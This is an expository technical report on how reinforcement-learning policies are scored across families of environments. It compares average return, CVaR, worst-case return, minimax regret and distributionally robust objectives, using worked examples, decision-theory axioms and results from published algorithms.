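# Regret, worst-case and distributional objectives for reinforcement learning across families of environments

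## What it means to perform well across a family of environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the textbook case, the agent trains in the same environment where it will later work. Many applications instead involve a family of environments that share the same actions and task format but differ in a few adjustable parameters. For example, a navigation agent trains in simulated mazes whose walls the designer can move, and must then cross a maze it has never seen. A walking robot trains in a simulator with adjustable floor friction, and must then walk on a floor whose friction nobody has measured. Researchers use the term "zero-shot transfer" for performance in a new environment without further training there.

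A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can do well in one member of the family and badly in another, so "performs well across the family" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to combine the results. Researchers mostly use one of four scores: the average over all members, the average over a fixed fraction of members where the policy does worst, the result in the single worst member, and the largest shortfall in any member from the best achievable result. Changing the score can change which of two policies ranks higher, and researchers have built different training methods around each score.

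### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of a single environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) write it as a tuple $M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma, \mu)$ in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $T$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, $R$ is the reward, and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In a maze, the state is the agent's position, the actions are moves, and the reward might be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal after 10 steps contributes a discounted reward of about 0.90, and reaching it after 100 steps contributes about 0.37.

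Agents often see only part of the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a rule that produces an observation from the state. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents with a limited field of view in mazes. A single observation seldom determines the agent's location, so memory helps. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a policy $\pi$ as a function from the whole history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action.

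To get from one environment to a family, Dennis and colleagues introduced the *underspecified* POMDP. It is an ordinary POMDP with one extra ingredient, a set $\Theta$ of free parameters that enter the transition function. Fixing a value $\theta \in \Theta$ gives a complete environment, which papers often call a level. For the maze, $\theta$ lists the positions of the walls and the goal; for the robot it can be a single number, the friction coefficient. *COvolve* (2026), a paper on environments that language models generate, treats the whole construction as a set of POMDPs, and that is the easiest way to picture it. (The 2020 definition also lets $\theta$ change at every time step, so that it can describe forces pushing on a robot's joints throughout an episode. Below, $\theta$ stays fixed for the episode.)

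The return of a policy in environment $\theta$ is its expected discounted sum of rewards there:

$$U_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The robot cannot sense $\theta$ directly, but it may be able to infer it by taking a careful step and registering how far the foot slides, and then walk accordingly. Lutz and colleagues point out that a policy with memory can use the transitions it observes to infer which MDP is active and then switch to behaviour suited to that MDP. (They therefore forbid memory, because they want to count how many distinct policies a designer must prepare.) A single policy can thus contain many behaviours, so asking for one policy across a family is less restrictive than it sounds. But if two environments demand different actions and the policy cannot tell them apart in time, or at all, no single policy is best in both, and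 some shortfall is unavoidable.

### Four scores in one notation

Let $P$ be a probability distribution over $\Theta$. The average return is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right].$$

Domain randomisation means drawing training environments from a fixed $P$ and maximising this quantity.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst $\alpha$ share of environments. If $q_u(\pi)$ is the $u$-quantile of the policy's return across the family, then

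$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(\pi)\,du.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the return in the worst environment to which $P$ gives any weight. The environments in the tail depend on the policy, since an environment that is hard for one policy may be easy for another. The tail reflects only variation between environments, because $U_\theta(\pi)$ already averages over the randomness within each episode.

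The worst-case return is $\min_{\theta} U_\theta(\pi)$, and maximising it is the maximin objective. Reinforcement-learning papers, including *COvolve* and work by Dennis and colleagues, tend to call this objective "minimax", describing it from the viewpoint of an opponent who minimises the return.

Regret compares the policy with the best one for that particular environment, $\pi^\star_\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^\star_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

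Minimax regret selects the policy $\pi$ that minimizes $\max_\theta \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$. The comparison is demanding because $\pi^\star_\theta$ can be tailored to $\theta$, while $\pi$ has to identify which environment it is in.

The scores require different inputs. Average return and CVaR require a defensible distribution $P$, while worst-case return requires only the boundaries of $\Theta$. Regret requires those boundaries and the best achievable return in every environment, which is unknown in large problems. Even if those returns were known, minimizing worst-case regret would still be hard. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding a deterministic, memoryless policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a finite set of MDPs is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, although a single discounted MDP can be solved in polynomial time.

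Under a fixed $P$, a policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable returns minus the policy's average return. The first term is constant, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return. Regret and return give different objectives only when combined with a maximum, which makes the worst environment count for more than the others. The objectives then differ because the environment with the lowest return need not be the one with the largest regret.

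"Regret" has another meaning in online learning, and the two are easy to confuse. There the agent faces one unknown environment and improves as it goes, using policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$ in successive episodes. Its regret is the running total

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(U_\theta(\pi^\star_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi_k)\right),$$

the price of learning. An agent that ends up playing perfectly still carries the cost of its early mistakes in this sum. The regret in this report concerns one finished policy, which no longer trains, and the maximum runs over environments where the sum ran over time. The two share an ancestor: Dennis and colleagues trace the modern literature on bandits (repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs) back to the minimax regret rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951.

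### Four policies and three winners

Suppose a family has three environments with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and four policies are all that is available. Their returns are:

| Policy | θ1 (0.80) | θ2 (0.15) | θ3 (0.05) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 10 | 29 | 10 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 4 | 69.2 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 2 | 44.1 | 2 |

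The best achievable returns are 100 in θ1, 80 in θ2 and 10 in θ3. Subtracting each policy's return from these gives the regrets:

| Policy | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 6 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 8 | 60 |

Policy A has the highest average return, 83, because it is perfect in the common environment, θ1, which has a weight of 0.80. It is poor in θ2 and useless in θ3. Policy B has the highest worst-case return, 10, but its average is 54 points below A's. Policy C has the smallest maximum regret. Its return is never more than 25 below the best possible in any environment, while the largest shortfall is 60 for A and D and 70 for B. Policy D has the best return in θ2 but is not the best policy by any of the scores.

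CVaR switches between these choices as $\alpha$ changes. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the tail is just θ3 for every policy, and B scores highest. At $\alpha = 0.20$ the scores are 15 for A, 25 for B, 46 for C and 30.5 for D. (D's tail consists of θ3 and part of θ1, its next-worst environment.) C scores highest until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.45, and A does from there up to $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR equals the average return. CVaR and minimax regret can therefore both select C, even though CVaR measures raw return in the tail and regret measures the distance from the best return in each environment.

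### The decision rules behind the scores

Decision theorists studied this problem, which they call *decision under ignorance*, decades before deep reinforcement learning existed. A person must choose an act, knowing the payoff of each act in each possible state of the world but not the probabilities of those states. In reinforcement learning, the acts are policies, the states of the world are environments and the payoffs are returns. Dennis and colleagues drew this connection explicitly, matching uniform domain randomisation to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, training against the lowest return to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and training against the highest regret to Savage's minimax regret.

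The match with Laplace is only partial. The Laplace rule, as Gustafsson (2022) states it in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives every state whose probability is unknown the same probability and then maximises expected utility. With equal weights, the averages in the table are 40 for A, 23.3 for B, 46.3 for C and 40.7 for D, so C wins. A wins only if the designer has grounds for the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the choice is then ordinary expected-utility maximisation rather than a decision under ignorance. Domain randomisation covers both cases, and which one applies depends largely on whether $P$ came from data or from a default setting in a simulator.

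Milnor (1951) compared the rules in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, using axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet. Three of these axioms distinguish the rules discussed here.

Column duplication requires that splitting a state into two identical copies change nothing, and Laplace's rule violates it. In Gustafsson's example, one option yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while another yields 1 and 7. If the two states are equally likely, the first option has the higher average, 5 to 4. If the second state is split in two and each of the three states gets a probability of one third, the second option has the higher average, 5 to 4. The robot's designer faces the same problem, because the trained robot depends on which scale is sampled uniformly. If friction ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, uniform sampling of friction puts 22% of training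 floors below 0.3, while uniform sampling of its logarithm puts 48% there.

Bonus invariance requires that adding a constant to every payoff in one state not change the choice, because the bonus is the same for every option. *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of TU Delft lecture slides, lists Wald's worst-case rule among those that violate this requirement. For example, adding 50 to every return in θ3 changes the worst-case choice from B to C but does not change any regret.

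Savage's minimax regret rule violates row adjunction, the condition that adding an option should not reorder the existing ones. Adding a fifth policy with returns (0, 130, 0) would shift the rule's choice from C to D, even though the new policy is not chosen, because it raises the best return in θ2, against which regret is measured. In reinforcement learning, the minimax regret policy therefore depends on the class of policies used to calculate regret.

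Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy column duplication together with four other conditions: transitivity, an axiom like row adjunction, symmetry between states, and strong dominance. Strong dominance requires a rule to prefer an option that is nowhere worse and somewhere better. If he is right that the other four are harder to give up, column duplication is the one to reject. Every plausible rule then depends on how the states are divided, and the critics' objection to Laplace's rule applies to all of them. Wald's and Savage's rules both violate strong dominance because each scores a policy by a single extreme entry, so they can declare a tie even when one policy is nowhere worse and somewhere better.

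*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that Milnor's axioms single out maximin only when the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. Otherwise, a rule that ignores the bad states can satisfy the axioms too. The same holds for minimax regret, with a different list of axioms. For example, if every policy earns 0 in a maze whose goal lies behind solid wall, and no policy earns less than 0 anywhere, the required overlap is missing, and the axioms give no reason to let that maze decide the choice.

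### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

Under both worst-case return and minimax regret, the agent seeks the best policy against the worst environment, so both objectives define two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses an environment (or a probability distribution over environments) to lower the agent's return or raise its regret. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Beukman and colleagues recall the classical result that such an equilibrium exists whenever both players have finitely many strategies and may randomise, and that the agent's equilibrium strategy then has the best possible worst-case payoff.

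In the table, the game over returns has an equilibrium in which the agent plays B and the adversary plays θ3. Against B, the adversary can do no better than θ3, and in θ3 no policy earns more than B's 10. The adversary puts all its weight on one environment, which agrees with *COvolve*'s definition of this kind of adversary as a point distribution.

The game over regrets has no such fixed pair. If the agent plays C, the adversary prefers θ1, where C's regret is 25. The agent would then switch to A, which has no regret in θ1, and the adversary would move to θ2, where A's regret is 60. In equilibrium, both players randomize: the adversary plays θ1 with probability 8/13 and θ2 with probability 5/13, and the agent plays C with probability 12/13 and A with probability 1/13. The agent's expected regret is then about 23.1 in both θ1 and θ2, slightly below the maximum of 25 from always playing C,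 and about 6.3 in θ3, which the adversary never plays.

These solutions are theoretical. When both players are neural networks, they are trained by gradient steps, and Dennis and colleagues note that learning with several agents may not converge.

### The objective and the training distribution

An objective ranks trained policies, and a training distribution determines which environments the agent trains on. Domain randomisation uses the same distribution $P$ for both, since the agent trains on environments drawn from $P$ and its score is the average over $P$. Under the other objectives, training and scoring do not match in this way.

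If a designer freezes the adversary's equilibrium mixture, 8/13 on θ1 and 5/13 on θ2, and trains an agent on it to maximise average return, A and C earn exactly the same (900/13, or about 69). The agent could therefore settle on either, even though A's largest regret is 60 and C's is 25. The mixture protects against A only if the adversary can still respond by shifting to θ2 whenever the agent favours A.

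Dennis and colleagues consider rankings of deterministic policies in a finite family of environments and set two requirements for a sensible ranking. If one policy's worst return exceeds another's best, the ranking must not put the second policy above the first. It must also treat policies with the same constant return as equal. They prove that every such ranking is equivalent to average return under some distribution $\Lambda(\pi)$ over environments, which may change with the policy $\pi$. This result does not guarantee that an agent trained on $\Lambda(\pi)$ will reach the best policy.

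At equilibrium, the agent also gets no training in environments to which the adversary gives no weight, such as θ3 in the regret game. This doesn't matter in the table, where choosing row C fixes what happens in θ3, but a neural network's behaviour in θ3 depends on what carries over from θ1 and θ2. Beukman and colleagues make the same observation about minimax regret in general. Once the adversary's distribution stops changing at equilibrium, the agent has no chance to improve on levels outside it, even where improvement is possible.

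Designers also have a reason to shape the training distribution whatever the objective, which is that some sets of environments teach faster than others. *PACE* (2026), a paper on unsupervised environment design (training in which an adversary or selection rule keeps choosing environments to suit the current policy), notes that $\Theta$ may be very large or continuous, so the agent only ever observes a small subset of environments. Experiments seldom separate the effect of this subset from the effect of the objective. When Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED, their method of training on high-regret environments, they measured the success rate on a handful of mazes, several of which a person had designed to be difficult. This success rate is neither worst-case regret over the family nor an average over $P$. A regret-trained agent can do well on such a test because minimax regret is the better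 objective, or because high-regret mazes are better practice for any objective.

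## The case for optimising over a distribution: averages, tails and ambiguity sets

Domain randomisation is the simplest way to prepare an agent for a family of environments. It became popular in robotics as a way to train a policy in simulation and then run it on a real machine. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) dates an early use to 2017, when Sadeghi and Levine trained a collision-avoidance policy for real-world navigation. CVaR and distributionally robust objectives also start from a distribution over environments, but distributionally robust objectives allow for that distribution being wrong.

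### Domain randomisation

At each training step, the program draws a new batch of parameter values from $P$, builds a simulated environment for each value, runs the current policy for one episode in each environment, and changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises the batch's average return. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) contrasts this resampling with earlier methods in robust control and robot learning, which fixed their set of sampled systems at the start.

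If $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, the gradient that the loop needs is

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[U_\theta(\pi_\phi)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[\nabla_\phi U_\theta(\pi_\phi)\right].$$

The gradient can move inside the average because $P$ does not depend on the policy. A designer can therefore use an ordinary single-environment policy-gradient algorithm and train it on episodes from environments sampled from $P$. Every episode contributes to the update. The training distribution stays fixed while the agent learns because no second network picks the environments. The designer also doesn't need to estimate the best achievable return.

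Domain randomisation is also the right method when the designer knows how often each environment will occur. Suppose a company's robots meet θ1, θ2 and θ3 in the proportions 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 from the table of four policies. The company then averages about 83 points per episode with policy A and 69.2 with policy C, so it loses 13.8 points per episode by choosing C. One objection is that A's return of 0 in θ3 could mean a broken robot. A defender of averaging can reply that the reward should then include a penalty for breaking a robot, in which case the average gives breakages their proper weight and adding further caution counts them twice. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a penalty for every failure and takes the company's point of view, whereas a customer who owns one robot gets the return on a single floor rather than the average over all floors.

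A policy with memory can also do better on average by testing the floor first, if the information is worth the time it takes. The best policy with memory, judged by this average, is Bayes-optimal with $P$ as its prior belief about $\theta$.

Domain randomisation is a hard baseline to beat. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025) describes it as simple and effective for moving robot policies out of simulation. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the leading regret-based methods of the time failed to outperform it on a simulated multi-robot navigation task. Theoretical results are more limited. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the 2026 paper on LQR synthesis shows how to compute the optimal domain-randomised controller efficiently by sampling new systems during training. But according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement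 Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), every known bound on the gap between simulated and real performance under domain randomisation assumes at least that the set of actions is finite, while most robot controllers output continuous actions.

### What the designer has to choose

The designer first decides which parameters to vary. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual randomisation, which changes features such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which changes the simulated physics. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five factors in the training data of robot-manipulation models and found that varying camera position and table height gave larger gains than varying background, lighting or clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best.

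The same experiments compared drawing new values once per episode with drawing them at every frame, and drawing them at every frame did better across tasks. This is reasonable for backgrounds, which the policy should ignore, but it would be strange for floor friction. A policy cannot learn about a floor that changes at every step, so the trained robot would have no reason to test the floor first.

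*AgentRobustBench* (2026) gives the usual argument for wide randomisation ranges, which is that a broad distribution makes the target environment less likely to fall outside what the agent has trained on. (That paper applies domain randomisation to language-model agents that call software tools, varying text noise, failed calls and distractor tools instead of friction and mass.) But with a broader range, the policy spends training time on environments that may never occur and may have to compromise between them.

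Finally, the designer chooses the distribution within the ranges. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) gives its distribution in full for a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Torso mass followed a bell curve with mean 6.0 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3.0 and 9.0. Ground friction had mean 2.0 and limits of 1.5 and 2.5, and joint damping and joint inertia had similar settings. These numbers represent a belief about the target robot, and the trained policy depends on them.

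Adaptive versions change the distribution during training. Some widen the ranges as the agent improves, some search for parameter values on which the current policy performs poorly, and some use data from the real robot to make the simulator match it more closely. Only the last kind is meant to make $P$ more accurate. The other two depart from a fixed $P$ to speed up learning or build robustness, so the agent no longer sees environments at the frequencies the designer expects.

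### Conditional value at risk

An average can hide a minority of bad results. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) give the example of a product that performs poorly for 10% of clients, which may deter others however good its average performance is. They also reject maximising the return in the worst case, because in some problems, such as certain medical treatments, no policy can prevent the worst outcome. CVaR lies between the average and worst-case objectives.

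Besides the integral over quantiles given earlier, CVaR has a form that is easier to optimise. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state it for costs. For returns the signs flip:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \max_{w}\left\{ w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[\max(w - U_\theta(\pi),\, 0)\right]\right\}.$$

The best $w$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the returns. For policy C at $\alpha = 0.20$, this is 60. Only θ3 has a lower return, by 56 points with probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall below 60 is $0.05 \times 56 = 2.8$. The formula then gives $60 - 2.8/0.20 = 46$. It also works when only part of an environment's probability belongs in the tail. For policy D, the quantile is 40, its return in θ1. Averaging over every environment with a return of 40 or less would include all of θ1's probability and give 37.8. The formula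 includes only enough of it to bring the tail's probability to $\alpha$, which gives the correct value of 30.5.

Notation varies between papers. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) follows a common convention in which the level is the share outside the tail, so its CVaR at 0.9 refers to the hardest 10% of tasks. Here $\alpha$ is always the share in the tail.

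CVaR has a second reading, known as its dual form, in which an opponent reweights the environments:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right] \;:\; 0 \le Q(\theta) \le \frac{P(\theta)}{\alpha},\ \sum_\theta Q(\theta) = 1\right\}.$$

The opponent may choose any new set of probabilities, provided that none exceeds $1/\alpha$ times its original value. The best strategy for the opponent is to raise the worst environment to its cap, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The results for the four policies are:

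| α | Highest allowed weight on θ1, θ2, θ3 | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 83 | 29 | 69.2 | 44.1 | A |
| 20% | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 15 | 25 | 46 | 30.5 | C |
| 5% | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | B |

At $\alpha = 100\%$ the opponent cannot change anything. At 20% it can multiply each probability by up to 5, so against C it puts 0.25 on θ3 and 0.75 on θ2, for a score of $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 60 = 46$. At 5% it can put all the probability on θ3, and the score becomes the worst-case return. B is best until $\alpha$ reaches 6%, and C is best just above that.

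The dual form shows that CVaR guarantees a minimum average even if the assumed probabilities are wrong, within limits. If θ2 occurs up to 75% of the time and θ3 up to 25%, policy C still averages at least 46, while A's average could fall to 15. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) makes the same connection by treating the distribution over tail tasks as a shifted version of the original, and CVaR as a measure of robustness to such shifts.

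### EPOpt: training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran and colleagues' EPOpt algorithm was an early attempt to optimise CVaR across environments with deep reinforcement learning. In each round, it samples 240 parameter settings and runs the current policy once in each, for up to 1,000 steps. It then performs a standard policy-gradient update using only the episodes with the lowest $\alpha$ share of returns, which is 24 episodes at $\alpha$ = 10%.

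Starting this way made learning unstable when $\alpha$ was small. A policy-gradient method learns by making good episodes more likely and bad ones less likely, and a batch made up of failures contains little that is worth repeating. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used every episode for the first 100 rounds and only the tail for the last 100. They then tested the hopping robot on a grid of parameter combinations:

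| α | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| 50% | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| 20% | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| 10% | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| 5% | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes instead of all of them lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile, a good trade-off for anyone who cares about the tail. But the 10th percentile did not rise steadily as the fraction shrank. It was lower when training on the worst half than when training on everything. At 5%, where each update used only 12 episodes, both the mean and the 10th percentile were lower than at 10%.

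A policy trained on one simulator with average parameters reached a mean of 1710 and a 10th percentile of 414. Ordinary domain randomisation, shown in the 100% row, raised these to 3224 and 1354 before any emphasis on the tail. The grid gives more weight to extreme parameter combinations than the bell curves used in training, so the means in the table are not the averages that domain randomisation maximises.

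### Uncertain environments and bad luck

EPOpt's algorithm does not quite match its stated objective. The objective ranks environments by expected return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes. An episode can be among the 24 with the lowest returns because the robot is heavy or because the robot started in an awkward position.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the discounted sum of rewards is a random variable even in a fully known environment, because the path through the states is random. A designer can apply CVaR to that randomness, to the uncertainty about $\theta$, or to both, and the choice can change the policy. Suppose that in every environment of a family, a fast gait earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, when the robot trips, while a slow gait always earns 80. The fast gait's expected return is 90 in every environment,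 so its CVaR over environments is 90 at every $\alpha$, and it ranks above the slow gait. CVaR over episodes at 10% reverses the ranking, because it is 0 for the fast gait and 80 for the slow one. CVaR over environments suits a designer who is unsure which robot the factory will deliver, while CVaR over episodes suits one who must avoid falls.

Chow and colleagues proved that, in a single decision process, the CVaR of an episode's total cost at level $1/\eta$ equals the worst expected cost that an opponent can cause by multiplying transition probabilities, as long as the product of the multipliers along any path is at most $\eta$. This limit covers the whole episode, so the opponent cannot make the largest change at every step. So here too, caution about luck within an environment is equivalent to caution about a certain kind of error in its transition probabilities. That error need not resemble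 a wrong friction coefficient, which stays the same for the whole episode.

The distinction also affects the gradient. When the tail consists of episodes, a change in the policy changes how probable the bad episodes are, and episodes move in and out of the tail. Policy-gradient methods usually reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, such as a learned estimate of the expected return. Greenberg and colleagues recall an earlier result that, with a tail of episodes, any baseline other than the $\alpha$-quantile biases the gradient, sometimes so badly that it points the wrong way. When the tail consists of environments, this difficulty disappears. The policy has no influence on $P(\theta)$, and Greenberg and colleagues prove that the gradient, in the notation used here, is

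$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P}\left[\nabla_\phi U_\theta(\pi_\phi) \,\middle|\, U_\theta(\pi_\phi) \le q_\alpha(\pi_\phi)\right],$$

provided that returns vary continuously across environments. Any baseline that does not depend on the policy's weights leaves this gradient unbiased, which lets a designer use modern training algorithms unchanged.

### CVaR in meta-learning

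Greenberg and colleagues study meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent gets one or more episodes in an unfamiliar environment and adapts as it goes. Their first algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs the agent several times in each sampled environment, averages the returns, and trains on all the runs from the $\alpha$ share of environments with the lowest averages. Averaging separates hard environments from unlucky episodes. But the experiments used only one run per environment, so luck could still affect which environments ranked lowest.

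CVaR-ML discards as much data as EPOpt does, and keeping only a share $\alpha$ of the runs multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by about $1/\alpha$. The second algorithm, RoML, avoids this by sampling hard environments more often and training on all the runs. It describes the training distribution by a few adjustable numbers, such as the rate of an exponential distribution. After each batch, it moves the distribution towards the environments with the lowest returns, by default at least the lowest 20%. Because the batch no longer follows $P$, RoML weights each environment by the ratio of its original to its current probability when it estimates where the tail of $P$ begins. If the sampler matched the tail exactly, the variance would be at most $\alpha$ times that of CVaR-ML.

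In a navigation task called Khazad Dum, the agent can cross a slippery bridge or take a longer, safer route, and the amount of rain varies between environments. An agent trained for average return took the bridge and occasionally fell. Agents trained for CVaR at 1% took the longer route, and RoML's average return was still competitive.

On twelve families of simulated walking and running robots, with $\alpha$ at 5%, RoML improved the CVaR of its starting algorithm in all 18 comparisons and slightly raised the average return in 5 of them. CVaR-ML failed to learn at all on the families built around a running "cheetah". When the robot's mass varied, for example, CVaR-ML had a CVaR of 38, against 1072 for VariBAD, an algorithm that maximises average return, and 1259 for RoML built on VariBAD. CVaR-ML and RoML have the same objective, so the failure is little evidence against CVaR as a goal. Greenberg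 and colleagues suggest that the small effective batch may be the cause, since the problem persisted after many training steps.

In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with newer methods. They compared training for average return, plain CVaR and a variant that protects the worst-off group of environments, using seven random seeds each. On three standard domain-randomisation tasks (a lunar lander and two robot arms), plain CVaR and the group method did poorly on both average return and CVaR, even though plain CVaR trains for CVaR directly.

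Qu and colleagues' own method, PDTS, builds on the predictive sampling of the earlier paper on model predictive task sampling. A small model learns to predict the policy's return from $\theta$ alone, so the program can screen many candidate environments without running the policy in them. PDTS screens 64 candidates for each one it trains on. Picking those with the highest predicted risk would approximate CVaR at $\alpha = 1/64$, or about 1.6%, but they show that this can fail when difficulty has a single peak in parameter space, because the selected environments cluster more tightly around that peak as the program screens more candidates. On one walking task, the earlier method's performance collapsed when it screened only 8 candidates for each one it trained on. PDTS therefore adds a bonus for choosing environments that lie far apart, and it scores the candidates with one random draw from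 the predictive model to add exploration.

With these changes, PDTS beat average-return training on the worst 10% of environments by more than 8% on all three tasks, and by 73% on the lunar lander. On one of the robot arms, it also reached the best average return of ordinary domain randomisation 2.4 times faster. The tail objective does not easily explain this faster improvement in the average. The speedup suggests that the selected environments were more useful for training, which may also explain part of the gain in the tail.

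### Ambiguity sets

CVaR's dual form allows a specific set of alternative distributions, those that stay below the cap of $P/\alpha$. Distributionally robust optimisation generalises the idea to other sets. For a family of environments it solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{Q \,:\, D(Q, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right],$$

where $D$ measures how far $Q$ lies from the reference $P$, and $\rho$ is the radius of the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) uses the same formula for one-step decisions, such as choosing a dose, where the population may differ from the one in the data.

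Increasing the radius moves the objective from the average towards the worst case. This is easiest to see with total variation distance, the share of probability that one must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. For policy A, the opponent moves probability from θ1, where A earns 100, to θ3, where it earns 0, so a radius of $\rho$ lowers A's score from 83 to $83 - 100\rho$ until θ1 has no probability left. C loses 71 points per unit of probability moved, and B loses 20. A is therefore best for radii up to about 0.48, C from there to about 0.79, and B beyond that. At 0.95 the opponent can put all the probability on θ3, and every score equals the worst-case return. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the same two extremes for the Wasserstein distance. A radius of zero allows only the reference distribution, and a large enough radius includes every distribution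 that puts all its weight on one scenario.

The choice of distance determines what kinds of error the policy guards against. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probabilities environment by environment. The worst distribution within a given radius weights each environment in proportion to $P(\theta)\,e^{-U_\theta(\pi)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ shrinks as the radius grows. This shifts weight smoothly towards environments with low returns, without a sharp cutoff for the tail. A radius of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ corresponds to entropic value at risk, a risk measure related to CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) treats both measures.

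Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move in parameter space and how far. Lowering the friction of every floor by 0.05 gives a distance of 0.05, and so does lowering the friction of one floor in ten by 0.5. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include environments to which the reference distribution gives no probability, if the simulator can produce them. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that a Kullback–Leibler ball excludes such environments. CVaR does too, since $1/\alpha$ times zero is zero. If training covers friction from 0.3 to 1.0, neither can include a floor at 0.25, however cautious the setting.

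Most research under the name "distributionally robust reinforcement learning" places the ambiguity in the dynamics of an environment, whereas the opponent in the formula above alters only how often each environment occurs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as a policy that keeps performing well when the deployed environment deviates from one nominal environment, and *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) defines its ambiguity sets around the probabilities of the next state.

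*Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) comes closer to the formula, because it models the dynamics as a weighted mixture of known components and lets the opponent change the weights. Policies trained without robustness lost performance sharply as the test weights moved away from the training weights, and every robust policy beat them when the shift was large.

### Objections and replies

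All these objectives depend on the reference distribution, which the designer may have little basis for choosing. Tail objectives can be more sensitive to it than the average. Suppose θ3 really occurs 1% of the time, and θ1 84%. CVaR at 5% then rises from 10 to 26 for policy B and from 4 to 48.8 for policy C, so an error of four percentage points in the frequency of a rare environment changes the choice from B to C. Policy A's average changes by only 4 points, and A still has the highest average.

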